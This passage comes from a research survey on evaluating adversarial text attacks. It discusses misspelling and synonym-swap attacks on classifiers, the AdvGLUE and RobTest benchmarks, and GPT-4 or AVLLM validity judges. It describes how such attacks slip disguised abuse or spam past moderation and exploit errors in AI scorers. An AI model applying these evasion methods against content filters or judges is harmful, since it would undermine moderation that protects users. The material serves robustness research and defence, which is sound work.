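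Other evidence that people disguise words by hand comes from *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), which presents ANTHRO, an attack that collects altered spellings people have written online and reuses them. The paper reports that ANTHRO had the best balance of success, preserved meaning and stealth among the attacks compared, in both automatic tests and studies with people.

Whether naturalness matters depends on what the reader has to do. A target of abuse only has to understand it, as does someone receiving leaked company secrets, who wants the information and will put up with strange spelling. Readers of fake news and fake product reviews also have to believe what they read. A spam advertisement may need only a readable offer, but a spam message posing as a bank has to look genuine. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read fluently, and object only to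 putting fluency ahead of the harmful message.

Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise say that the right criteria depend on the threat, and they exempt systems that involve no people. Their 60.3% suspicion rate is therefore a serious problem for an attack meant to spread fake news but hardly matters for one meant to deliver an insult, while lost validity matters for both.

The number of attempts matters too. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, estimate that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day, and they normally allow their attacks 50 queries per text. PSO, which used 140,956 queries per review, would be useless under such a limit. The paper also reports that human evaluators in an earlier competition found that replacing words often changed the meaning of a whole phrase.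 The paper's attack therefore has a language model rephrase short passages, breaks each new version into separate changes and tries combinations of these. Automatic similarity scores had matched human judgement poorly in the competition, so two linguists compared the results for meaning and naturalness.

Later researchers have not always followed these priorities. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests an attack on the security datasets that Chen and colleagues assembled, and measures text quality with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a language model's fluency score and a count of new grammar errors. Chen and colleagues treat fluency and grammar as secondary, and none of the three scores can show whether an altered spam message is still spam.

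### Training on unrealistic attacks

Adversarial examples that no attacker would use might still help a defender train a more robust model. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of the early literature, treats obvious misspellings and grammar errors as acceptable only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks.

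They classed DeepWordBug as unrealistic because it misspells words, and TextFooler and PWWS as realistic because they swap synonyms. They then trained DistilBERT for one round on ordinary texts and four rounds on examples from either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. The table gives the model's accuracy after attack.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
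|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Short film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| AG News, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on synonym swaps, and extending it to 20 rounds never closed the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's internal representations of the texts. DeepWordBug's misspellings shifted these representations in much the same direction as TextFooler's synonym swaps, which may explain the partial protection. But DeepWordBug's examples clustered in a few areas while TextFooler's spread more widely, so they probably exposed the model to fewer kinds of error. Outside text, unrealistic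 examples gave complete protection against the tested attack on a detector of malicious network traffic, but almost none in a test with malware.

The text experiment does not isolate the effect of realism. TextFooler and PWWS both replace words, while DeepWordBug changes letters, so a model may learn most from the kind of change it will later face. The labelling of attacks as realistic or unrealistic is also doubtful. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a year later that readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, and Chen and colleagues think real attackers use misspelling most and are unlikely to use synonym attacks.

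Dyrmishi and colleagues showed that a spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successes and only 7.3% of TextFooler's, which is a good reason to run one before the classifier. A defence designed for synonym attacks can be weak against misspellings. Chen and colleagues tested one that replaces unusually rare words with common ones. On offensive tweets, it corrected the model's answer for 85% of TextFooler's successes but for only 12.8% of ROCKET's and under 1% of the strongest DeepWordBug version's. A moderation team that trained and tested only against synonym swaps could therefore report a low attack success rate and still miss the misspelled abuse that its users post.

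## Scores and benchmarks that account for meaning

Attack success rate measures an attack's effect on a model's output but not on its input. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a score that measures both. The paper studies machine translation, where there is no label to flip and a change to a sentence may correctly change its translation. Under its criterion, an attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the output. Michel, Li and colleagues point out that without the requirement to preserve the source's meaning, replacing "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly" would count as an attack.

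### Damage to the translation against damage to the source

The score needs two similarity measures, each running from 0 to 1. Source similarity, s_src, compares the original sentence with the altered one. Target similarity, s_tgt, compares a system's translation with a reference translation written by a person. The relative loss on the target side is the share of the target similarity that the attack removes:

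d_tgt = (s_tgt before the attack − s_tgt after the attack) ÷ s_tgt before the attack

If the attack leaves the translation as good as before or better, d_tgt is 0. Dividing by the starting score makes results comparable between languages that are easy and hard to translate. The attack succeeds if

s_src + d_tgt > 1

which is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src. In words, the translation must lose a larger share of its quality than the source lost of its meaning.

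Suppose a translation scores 0.60 against the reference before an attack and 0.45 after it. The relative loss is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. If the altered source has a similarity of 0.80 to the original, the loss and the similarity add up to 1.05 and the attack succeeds. If heavier changes lower the similarity to 0.70, the sum is 0.95 and the attack fails, although the translation is just as bad.

Michel and colleagues attacked systems that translate French, German and Czech into English, replacing three words per sentence. In one version of the attack, any word could replace any other. In a second, the new word had to be among the ten nearest neighbours of the old one in the system's own word embedding. A third swapped letters inside a word, turning "Pourquoi" into "Puorquoi", so that the system no longer recognised it. The averages for one French–English LSTM were:

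| Attack | Source similarity | Relative target loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Letter swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack does the most damage to the translation. But only the letter-swap attack damages the output more than the input, and it was the only one with an average sum above 1 on all twelve systems tested.

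These figures depend on the similarity measure, chrF, which scores two sentences by the short runs of characters they share. Michel and colleagues compared it with two other measures from translation research. BLEU counts shared runs of whole words, and METEOR matches individual words, including those with shared stems and synonyms. Annotators rated 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, well formed).

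| Correlation with human ratings | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF came first in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 still leaves a lot of disagreement with people. It was also uneven: on French sentences chrF reached about 0.6 for the two attacks that replace whole words but only 0.383 for letter swaps. So the measure is least reliable on the attack it ranks highest.

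In one published example, letter swaps turned "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which any French reader can decipher. The system's translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The attack counts as a failure even though the translation lost the month. The sentence is so short that two misspellings lower the source similarity to 0.54, and the relative loss is 0, probably because the reference began with "This is".

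The sum of source similarity and target loss has a different weakness when an attack reverses the meaning of one word. Suppose an attacker changes "hot" to "cold" in a long sentence and the system translates the new sentence perfectly. The new source loses a little character overlap with the original, and the new translation loses about as much with the old reference, so the sum is close to 1. Whether this flawless translation counts as broken then depends on how many letters the two words have in each language. Replacing chrF with human ratings would sharply lower the source similarity and raise the target loss by about as much, so the sum would again be near 1. A sensible user would therefore count an attack as successful only when the sum is clearly above 1.

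The sum can also be high for a bad attack. A source similarity of 0.3 and a target loss of 0.8 add up to 1.1, although little of the original sentence is left. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and adding them only where a single figure is needed. A researcher could also game the score by choosing the similarity measure. Michel and colleagues concede that chrF may favour letter swaps, and found that METEOR gives nearest-neighbour swaps the higher source similarity in Czech and German.

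The score takes little computation once reference translations exist. It adds little for classifiers, where the loss is either 0 or 1. Every flipped label would push the sum above 1 unless the two texts had nothing in common, so the user has to set a higher threshold, as Michel and colleagues note. The rule then becomes a minimum similarity score, which TextFooler and its successors already required.

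Meaning-preserving attacks were more useful for training than unrestricted ones. When the French–English LSTM was trained only on letter-swapped sentences, its relative loss under letter-swap attacks fell from 0.236 to 0.157, and its quality on ordinary text barely changed. Training only on sentences with unrestricted changes lowered ordinary quality from 55.7 to 53.4 on chrF's 100-point scale and made the system slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps. The robustness comparison favours letter-swap training because the test used the same kind of change, but ordinary quality dropped because the unrestricted examples paired altered sentences with translations that no longer fitted them.

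### AdvGLUE: filtering by machine and then by people

AdvGLUE, an adversarial test set published by Wang and colleagues in 2021, uses human readers as the final judges of its examples. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests: classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), detecting duplicate questions (QQP), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and recognizing entailment in two sets of text pairs (MNLI and RTE). Examples from automated attacks went through three filters.

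1. Transfer. Wang and colleagues attacked a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models voting together. They kept an example made against one of these only if it fooled the other two as well.
2. Size of the change. They dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words altered. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, they kept the examples with the highest BERTScore.
3. People. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. It stayed if at least four agreed on a label and that label was the original one.

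Workers qualified by labelling at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. AdvGLUE allowed misspellings and bad grammar as long as readers agreed on the label. One retained example changes "far less funny than the original" to "far smaller funny than the original", which is ungrammatical but still plainly negative. Another changes "influenced your life" to "infected your life", and the question still counts as a duplicate of one about influence. Because the workers were judging labels, AdvGLUE guarantees validity only in the narrow sense that the label still applies, not that the meaning is preserved.

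The breakdown that Wang and colleagues published does not support their figure of around 90% invalid examples, because most of the examples they discarded never reached an annotator. These are the averages for five word-level attacks, as shares of all the successful examples:

| Task | Failed to transfer | Changed too many words | Rejected by people | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
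| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |

Annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw, depending on the task, and nobody knows how they would have judged the others. A text may change all three models' answers because its correct label has changed, whereas one that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid. The transfer filter could therefore have left annotators with a worse sample than the attacks usually produce. The size filter would have the opposite effect if heavily altered texts are worse.

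Filtering also changed the ranking of the attacks. Before filtering, a sentence-level attack called T3 succeeded 91.2% of the time on MNLI, and TextBugger, which misspells words, succeeded 69.4% of the time. After filtering, T3 succeeded only 3.4% of the time, and TextBugger had the highest rate, at 8.9%. No attack had a filtered rate above 11% on any task. These filtered rates are lower bounds on the rate of valid successes, because the filters also removed valid examples that fooled only one model.

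The finished test set has 4,978 examples. About 15% come from sets that people wrote or designed as templates, and another 20% add a distraction such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". Neither group went through the filters, on the grounds that the examples were valid by construction or already checked by people.

| Model (2021) | Ordinary GLUE tasks | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
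| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

BERT did worse than random guessing on every task because Wang and colleagues selected most of the examples for fooling a near-copy of it. Ordinary fragility would not normally push a model below chance. Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model could rank higher just by making different mistakes from the ones used to build the set. They answer that ELECTRA, which was not used to build it, still scored below RoBERTa. That is good evidence that the models share weaknesses to some extent, but T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa were not used either, and all three scored above RoBERTa.

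### What a fixed test set loses as models change

Running an attack on a model can reveal that model's own weaknesses, while a fixed test set such as AdvGLUE covers only weaknesses of the models its makers attacked. A later model that scores well on AdvGLUE avoids many of the errors that BERT and RoBERTa shared, but it may make others that nobody searched for.

Closed commercial chat models are also hard to score on AdvGLUE, because Wang and colleagues kept the test examples secret and asked researchers to upload their models to a server, which the makers of closed models are unlikely to do. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that runs dozens of safety and security tests on such models, including 576 AdvGLUE prompts. Judging by that number, they probably used the small public development set, whose examples and answers have been online since 2021 and may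 well be in the models' training data.

The same platform runs AdvGLUE++, a set of 38,054 examples that other researchers made by running five word-level attacks against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three early open chat models. These targets are about two years newer, dating from 2023, but the basic problem remains.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *aiXamine*, report results for over 120 models. Google's Gemini 3 averaged about 85% on AdvGLUE and 69% on AdvGLUE++, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 averaged about 72% and 51%. Wang and colleagues found that single annotators agreed with the majority label on 85% to 92% of the filtered examples, depending on the task. Gemini 3 is therefore close to the point where a higher score would mean little, at least on AdvGLUE. These scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2021, which came from models trained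 on each task and tested on the hidden examples.

The gap between the two sets is harder to interpret. Deniz and colleagues treat AdvGLUE as the "clean" condition and AdvGLUE++ as the adversarial one, although both consist of adversarial examples. The comparison omits the models' accuracy on the unaltered texts, so readers can't tell how much of the error is due to the alterations. The 2025 paper's description of AdvGLUE++ also mentions no check by human readers. If there was none, some of the lost 16 to 21 points may come from texts whose correct label had changed.

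The most dramatic result in the 2026 paper shows why the missing baseline matters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 on the two sets combined, while a version distilled, or further trained, on a stronger model's outputs scored 2.6. Deniz and colleagues call this a collapse of robustness and attribute it to overconfident predictions. But most of the questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score around 50. The prompts ask for a single word, such as "yes" or "no", and a program extracts the label from the reply. The distilled model probably often failed to answer in the required form. It also scored only 10.0 on a separate test of restyled sentences, compared with 79.4 for the original model, which fits that explanation.

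Newer models do not always score better. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on adversarial questions, and they later added Qwen3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more robust overall than GPT-3.5, but the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 misclassified more adversarial inputs than the versions before and after it. Larger Llama and Qwen models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues note that AdvGLUE targeted small models of an older type, so some of the differences between versions may have little to do with how vulnerable each version is to an attack aimed at it.

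Checking the examples was inexpensive. At the published pay rates, having five people label one example cost between 40 cents and a dollar. The bigger burden is repeating the work, with new attacks and new annotators, whenever models advance. A developer could game the set by training on the public examples, or by training a model to ignore small edits. Since nearly all of the machine-made examples keep their original label, such a model would do well on them even if it also ignored edits that reverse the meaning. The human-written questions on negation and the order of events offer some protection against this, but there are few of them.

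### RobTest: scores by kind and degree of change

In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) returned to generating new attacks for each model. Several of them had built ROCKET, the attack that disguises abusive posts. Their toolkit, RobTest, reports a separate result for each of eight kinds of change: typing errors, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms, words suggested by a language model, other forms of the same word, rearranged sentence structure, and irrelevant text added at the end.

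Within each kind of alteration, RobTest alters texts to several degrees. For word changes, the degree is the share of words altered. For an attacker's deliberate misspellings, it is the number of character edits divided by the length of the text. For rearranged sentences, it is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and rearranged sentences. RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree and computes two scores. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which no altered version fools the model, which corresponds to after-attack accuracy. The average score is the share of altered versions that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the texts.

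Chen and colleagues then combine the scores for one kind of change into a single number that favours small changes, because they expect these to be valid more often. With θ₁ as the score at the highest degree and θₙ as the score at the lowest:

V₁ = θ₁, and then Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5. If a model scores 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% as the changes get smaller, the running value goes from 10% to 15%, 32.5%, 56.3% and finally 73.1%, compared with a plain average of 50%. The smallest changes get half of the final weight and the next smallest get a quarter. Chen and colleagues advise a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to give heavily altered texts more weight, but in their formula a smaller β gives those texts less weight and so produces a higher score.

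Their evidence that small changes are safer comes from three annotators who judged 50 successful examples for each kind and degree of change. An example counted as valid if its label was unchanged and the words that determine the label had kept their meaning. The table gives the share of examples that were valid.

| Kind of change | Degree 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other forms of the word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
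| Typing errors, one per altered word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| Typing errors, any number | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Irrelevant text added | 98% | 94% | 94% | 82% | 64% |
| Words from a language model | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 6% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Rearranged sentence | not rated | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Validity falls in nearly every row as the degree of change rises. With 50 examples per cell, a difference such as 44% against 32% could be chance, but the fall across a whole row for synonyms or typing errors could not. Chen and colleagues also sorted examples by grammar errors, sentence similarity and how predictable the text was to a language model, but none of these separated valid from invalid examples as steadily as the degree of change did.

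The differences between rows are larger still. An attack can change the grammatical form of 80% of the words and nearly always leave the text valid, while synonym attacks that alter only 5% of the words make it invalid more than half the time. A rule that assumes small changes keep the text valid therefore works for misspellings and distractions, but for word replacements, which most attacks in this literature use, it gives half the weight to a score that invalid successes have already distorted.

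One-word reversals explain much of this. Chen and colleagues quote a review sentence beginning "I love the way that it took chances", in which BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate". That swap alone turns praise into criticism, but it changes only 4.5% of the sentence's 22 words, which is below the lowest degree in the table. In "the food was good", changing "good" to "bad" alters 25% of the words. RobTest would give the second reversal much less weight than the first, only because its sentence is shorter. Counting characters has the same problem, since changing "now" to "not" reverses the meaning of "The film is now worth seeing" with one edit in 28 characters, or 3.6%.

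Invalid texts affect the average score less than the worst-case score. A single reversal among 100 altered versions lowers the average for that text by at most one point, but it is enough to make the text count as broken in the worst case. Chen and colleagues include the average partly because heavy changes drive nearly every model's worst-case score towards zero, where it no longer separates the models. However, the average is a poor guide to how a model would perform against a determined attacker. RoBERTa handled 5% typing errors well on average but did much worse when one successful attack in 100 tries counted as a failure.

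RobTest's main advantage is that it reports separate scores. A developer can see that a model handles word endings well and misspellings badly, which a single success rate would not show. However, the method requires a lot of computing time. With 1,000 texts and 100 versions of each text for each of five degrees and eight kinds of change, one dataset requires about four million altered texts, and a full report repeats the test with an attack that uses the model's confidence scores. This is manageable for a RoBERTa model run on one's own machine but expensive for a commercial chat model.

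The eight kinds of change are public and the toolkit can generate training data from them, so a developer could train a model on exactly the changes used in the test. Whoever runs the test can also raise the average by generating easy alterations, or raise the combined score by adjusting β. As with AdvGLUE's machine-made examples, a model that ignored "not" would not score lower for doing so.

Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed weights with the share of valid examples that annotators found for each kind and degree of alteration. This would correct the worst mismatch, since a synonym score would then count for less than half as much as a word-form score at every degree. The new weights would reduce the influence of scores that include invalid successes, but they would not remove those successes. Removing them requires a person or, as in later work, a language model to label each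 altered text.

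## Success rates corrected by a language model's verdict on validity

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues gave this labelling job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They count an attack on an input as a success only if three conditions hold:

1. The model gives the altered text a wrong label.
2. The correct label of the altered text is the same as the original's.
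3. A detector, which is a separate program trained to tell altered texts from genuine ones, does not flag it.

corrected success rate = correctly classified inputs whose altered version meets all three conditions ÷ correctly classified inputs attacked

A detector that flagged every text would bring this rate to zero and make the system useless. Gupta and colleagues therefore report a second number next to it:

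defence failure rate = genuine inputs that the detector flags ÷ all genuine inputs

They consider the attacker successful if either number is high.

### Five attacks on 19 models

They tested 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models included versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each trained for the task it was tested on. They ran five attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug) on every model, using 100 sentence pairs from MultiNLI and 100 news articles from AG News.

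TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MultiNLI was 94.9% by the usual count and 6% by the corrected one. There were at most 100 inputs, so 6% is no more than six texts. Of the attacks on MultiNLI, DeepWordBug had the smallest drop in success rate, at 51.5 percentage points. Its rate fell by 20.3 points on AG News.

The fall has two causes, which add up as follows when each is a share of the inputs attacked:

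usual rate − corrected rate = "successes" whose correct label had changed + valid successes that the detector caught

For the first cause, Gupta and colleagues report a label-altering rate, the share of attacked inputs whose correct label changed. On MultiNLI, it averaged about 40% across the models for three of the five attacks. It was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug, so TextFooler must be one of the three. On AG News, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%. Whether one sentence follows from another often depends on a single word, while several bad word swaps usually leave the topic of a sports report unchanged.

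If that 40% average also holds for GPT2-XL, checking validity alone would have left TextFooler with a success rate of roughly 55%. The detector would then account for the remaining drop of about 49 points, to the published 6%.

### The detector's part in the result

Gupta and colleagues built the detector by training BERT to distinguish ordinary training texts from TextFooler's versions of them. TextFooler therefore faced a detector that had learned from its own output. On MultiNLI the detector also caught between 40% and 84% of the valid successes of the other attacks, apart from BAE's, which got past it more often. On AG News it caught over 75% for every attack except BAE. (The printed formula for this measure divides by all attacked inputs. The percentages make sense only as shares of the valid successes, because DeepWordBug lost just 20.3 points on AG News.)

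Each attack stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer, whether or not the detector would flag the text. An attacker who could query the whole system would keep swapping words until a text fooled the classifier without being flagged, as with the voting defence that Hauser and colleagues tested only in part. The 6% figure therefore applies to attackers who do not know about the detector, and could be higher for those who do. The label condition does not have this weakness, because a model that changes its answer to match a changed label is still correct, whatever the attack.

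A success rate that includes a detector measures the model and the detector together, so a company that ran GPT2-XL without the detector would face the rate of roughly 55%.

The filter also flags some genuine inputs as attacks. This defence failure rate was 0.83% on AG News and 6.61% on MultiNLI, and Gupta and colleagues consider the system still functional. Suppose ten of every 1,000 inputs are attacks and the filter catches eight of them. It would also flag about eight genuine inputs on AG News, which may be acceptable, but about 65 on MultiNLI, so most of its alarms there would be false.

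### GPT-4 as the labeller

Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's labels were wrong 10% to 20% of the time. To check them, one of the researchers labelled 100 altered texts for each of two attacks on each dataset.

| Dataset and attack | Texts the researcher could not label | GPT-4's agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
| MultiNLI, DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
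| AG News, TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

GPT-4 was thus very reliable on news topics, and nearly all of its estimated error was on MultiNLI. The 20% error there makes the label-altering rate of 40% very uncertain. The true rate is 25% if GPT-4's only mistake was to give one in five unchanged texts a new label, and 50% if its only mistake was to miss one in five real changes.

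The agreement figures also exclude texts that the researcher could not label because they were incomprehensible or fitted two labels equally well. These made up more than a third of TextFooler's texts on MultiNLI. The formula does not treat them separately, so even an incomprehensible text meets the validity condition if GPT-4 gives it the original label.

GPT-4 could judge validity because it was much better at the task than most of the models under attack. Tramèr and colleagues had proved that a perfect validity check is as hard as the task itself. GPT-4 was a good approximation to such a check for testing GPT-2, but would be a poor one for testing GPT-4. Guo and colleagues use GPT-4o to check whether texts altered by their attack, LBA, still have the same correct label. In the same paper, LBA made a version of GPT-4o misclassify 71.7% of short film reviews within 50 queries each. Some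 of those successes are probably invalid, but synonym swaps can mislead the model so often that it is not an unbiased judge of whether they change the correct label.

### Asking whether the meaning survived

Gupta and colleagues suggest also requiring the altered text to be a paraphrase of the original, which they expect to lower success rates even more. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied a condition of this kind in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*. They asked people and GPT-4 to score how well each altered text preserved the original's meaning, and removed the texts that failed from the success rate. A2T in the table is an attack by Yoo and Qi with unusually many constraints.

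| Attack | Usual success rate | After people's verdict | After GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

Ranking the attacks by how many of their successes people judged valid exactly reverses the ranking by success rate. The attacks' average BERTScores differ little, ranging from 94.7 to 96.0 out of 100.

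Every figure in the table is a percentage of the inputs that the model had classified correctly. Zhou and colleagues write in their summary that attacks generate "up to 87.9% invalid adversarial examples", but 87.9 is the number of percentage points by which BAE's success rate fell after the correction. Invalid examples make up 88.3% of BAE's successes. The difference is larger for A2T, whose invalid examples amount to 45.2% of the inputs but 56% of its successes.

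TextFooler's 17.8% is far below the 85.9% from the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the survey's figure concerns sentiment, not meaning. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, five of the paper's authors judged the texts. They had an interest in the outcome, although they worked independently and followed the same instructions as GPT-4.

### A small model that scores validity

Asking GPT-4 about every text an attack tries would be slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, AVLLM, to do it. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack on 15,300 texts from five datasets, about four-fifths of them short film-review sentences. GPT-4 scored the successful examples from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning) and explained each score, which gave about 13,700 labelled pairs. To make AVLLM, they used 12,000 of these pairs to train TinyLlama,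 an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to write an explanation followed by a score.

GPT-4 gave a score of 1 to changing "little enthusiasm" to "much enthusiasm" and a 5 to changing "lady" to "woman". The middle of the scale is less clear. One reviewer called a film "far more witty than it is wise", and the attack changed this to "not more funny than it is wise". GPT-4 scored this pair 3, even though the change reverses the comparison.

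Researchers who use the scores must choose a cut-off, and that choice largely determines the result. For TextFooler against BERT on short film reviews, AVLLM reduced the success rate from 93.9% to 50.3% with a minimum score of 2, and to 16.0% with a minimum of 3. BAE's rate fell from 96.3% to 27.0% and 4.9% respectively. Sentence-similarity thresholds caused the same problem in 2020, but unlike a similarity score, each score on the validity scale has a meaning that readers can check.

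### Agreement with people

| Pair compared | Same score | Within one point | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 72% | 99% | 0.28 |
| AVLLM and people | 86% | 99% | 0.15 |
| AVLLM and GPT-4 | 66% | 97% | 0.39 |

Zhou and colleagues defend the scores mainly by citing the 99% agreement with people to within one point. But under the cut-off they often use, a 2 fails and a 3 passes, so a one-point difference can decide whether a text counts as valid. Most of the scores are also low, averaging between 1.2 and 2.7 depending on the attack, dataset and model. A program that gave every text a 2 would be within one point of the human score whenever that score was 1, 2 or 3. Exact matches are better evidence, and AVLLM matched people's scores exactly more often than GPT-4 did, although it had learned only from GPT-4's scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its specialised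 training.

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), another paper by Chiang and Lee, reports less reassuring results from an outside check with different judges. Three certified English teachers and ChatGPT rated 100 altered headlines from each of three attacks, using a scale of 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that the meaning had survived.

| Attack | Teachers | ChatGPT |
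|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT was more lenient than the teachers for all three attacks. It scored TextFooler 0.18 points higher than they did and BAE 0.69 points higher. Because the gap varies so much, a researcher can't remove the bias by subtracting a constant, and the bias also distorts comparisons between attacks. A newer judge could also be more lenient towards some attacks than others, even though ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023.

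Both the teachers and ChatGPT rated BAE best, while Zhou and colleagues found it worst, probably because the studies tested different versions of the attack. In TextAttack, BAE normally requires a very high sentence similarity, and Hauser and colleagues measured a success rate of only 14.3% for it on AG News. Zhou and colleagues measured 96.8% on AG News against BERT, which suggests much looser constraints. A validity rate therefore applies to an attack with particular settings, and can't be applied to another paper's success rate unless the settings match.

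### When attacks have to satisfy the scorer

AVLLM can also serve as a constraint during the attack. It scores each candidate text before the classifier sees it, and the attack discards any text below the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues tried this with A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler and averaged the results. GPT-4 then judged the successes. These are the figures for short film reviews:

| Added constraint | Success rate | After GPT-4's verdict | Seconds per success |
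|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 8.1 |
| AVLLM, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

According to GPT-4's verdicts, the attacks found more valid examples with AVLLM at 3 than with no added constraint, although their raw success rate was much lower. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, the corrected rate rose from 19.2% to 42.5%. An ordinary attack stops at the first text that fools the classifier, even if it is invalid, while the constrained attack has to keep searching for one that also scores well. The similarity thresholds also removed invalid texts, but they removed most of the valid ones as well. If GPT-4's verdicts are right, BERT's true vulnerability on short reviews was at least 37.8%, far above the 10.6%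 that TFAdjusted found.

But on short reviews, GPT-4 rejected 28% of the successful attacks that AVLLM had scored 3 or higher, and on SST-2 it rejected 31%. One accepted attack changed "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing".

The attacks seem to have exploited errors in AVLLM's scoring. When Zhou and colleagues used AVLLM only to filter the results of ordinary attacks, it was stricter than GPT-4. Averaged over the same four attacks on short reviews, 14.7% of the inputs had a success that AVLLM scored at least 3, compared with 25.6% that had one GPT-4 accepted. When the attacks searched for texts that AVLLM would pass, AVLLM was more lenient than GPT-4, at 52.3% against 37.8%. The same reversal occurred on SST-2. The two experiments used different samples, so the sizes of the gaps are approximate, but sampling is unlikely to explain a reversal this large on both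 datasets.

An attack can get invalid texts past the scorer without anyone intending it, as with the grammar checker in TFAdjusted. Suppose a scorer wrongly passes 5% of invalid texts, and an attack tries 30 invalid versions of one review. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 79%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar effect for judges of harmful output, when an attack keeps sampling responses until the judge flags one.

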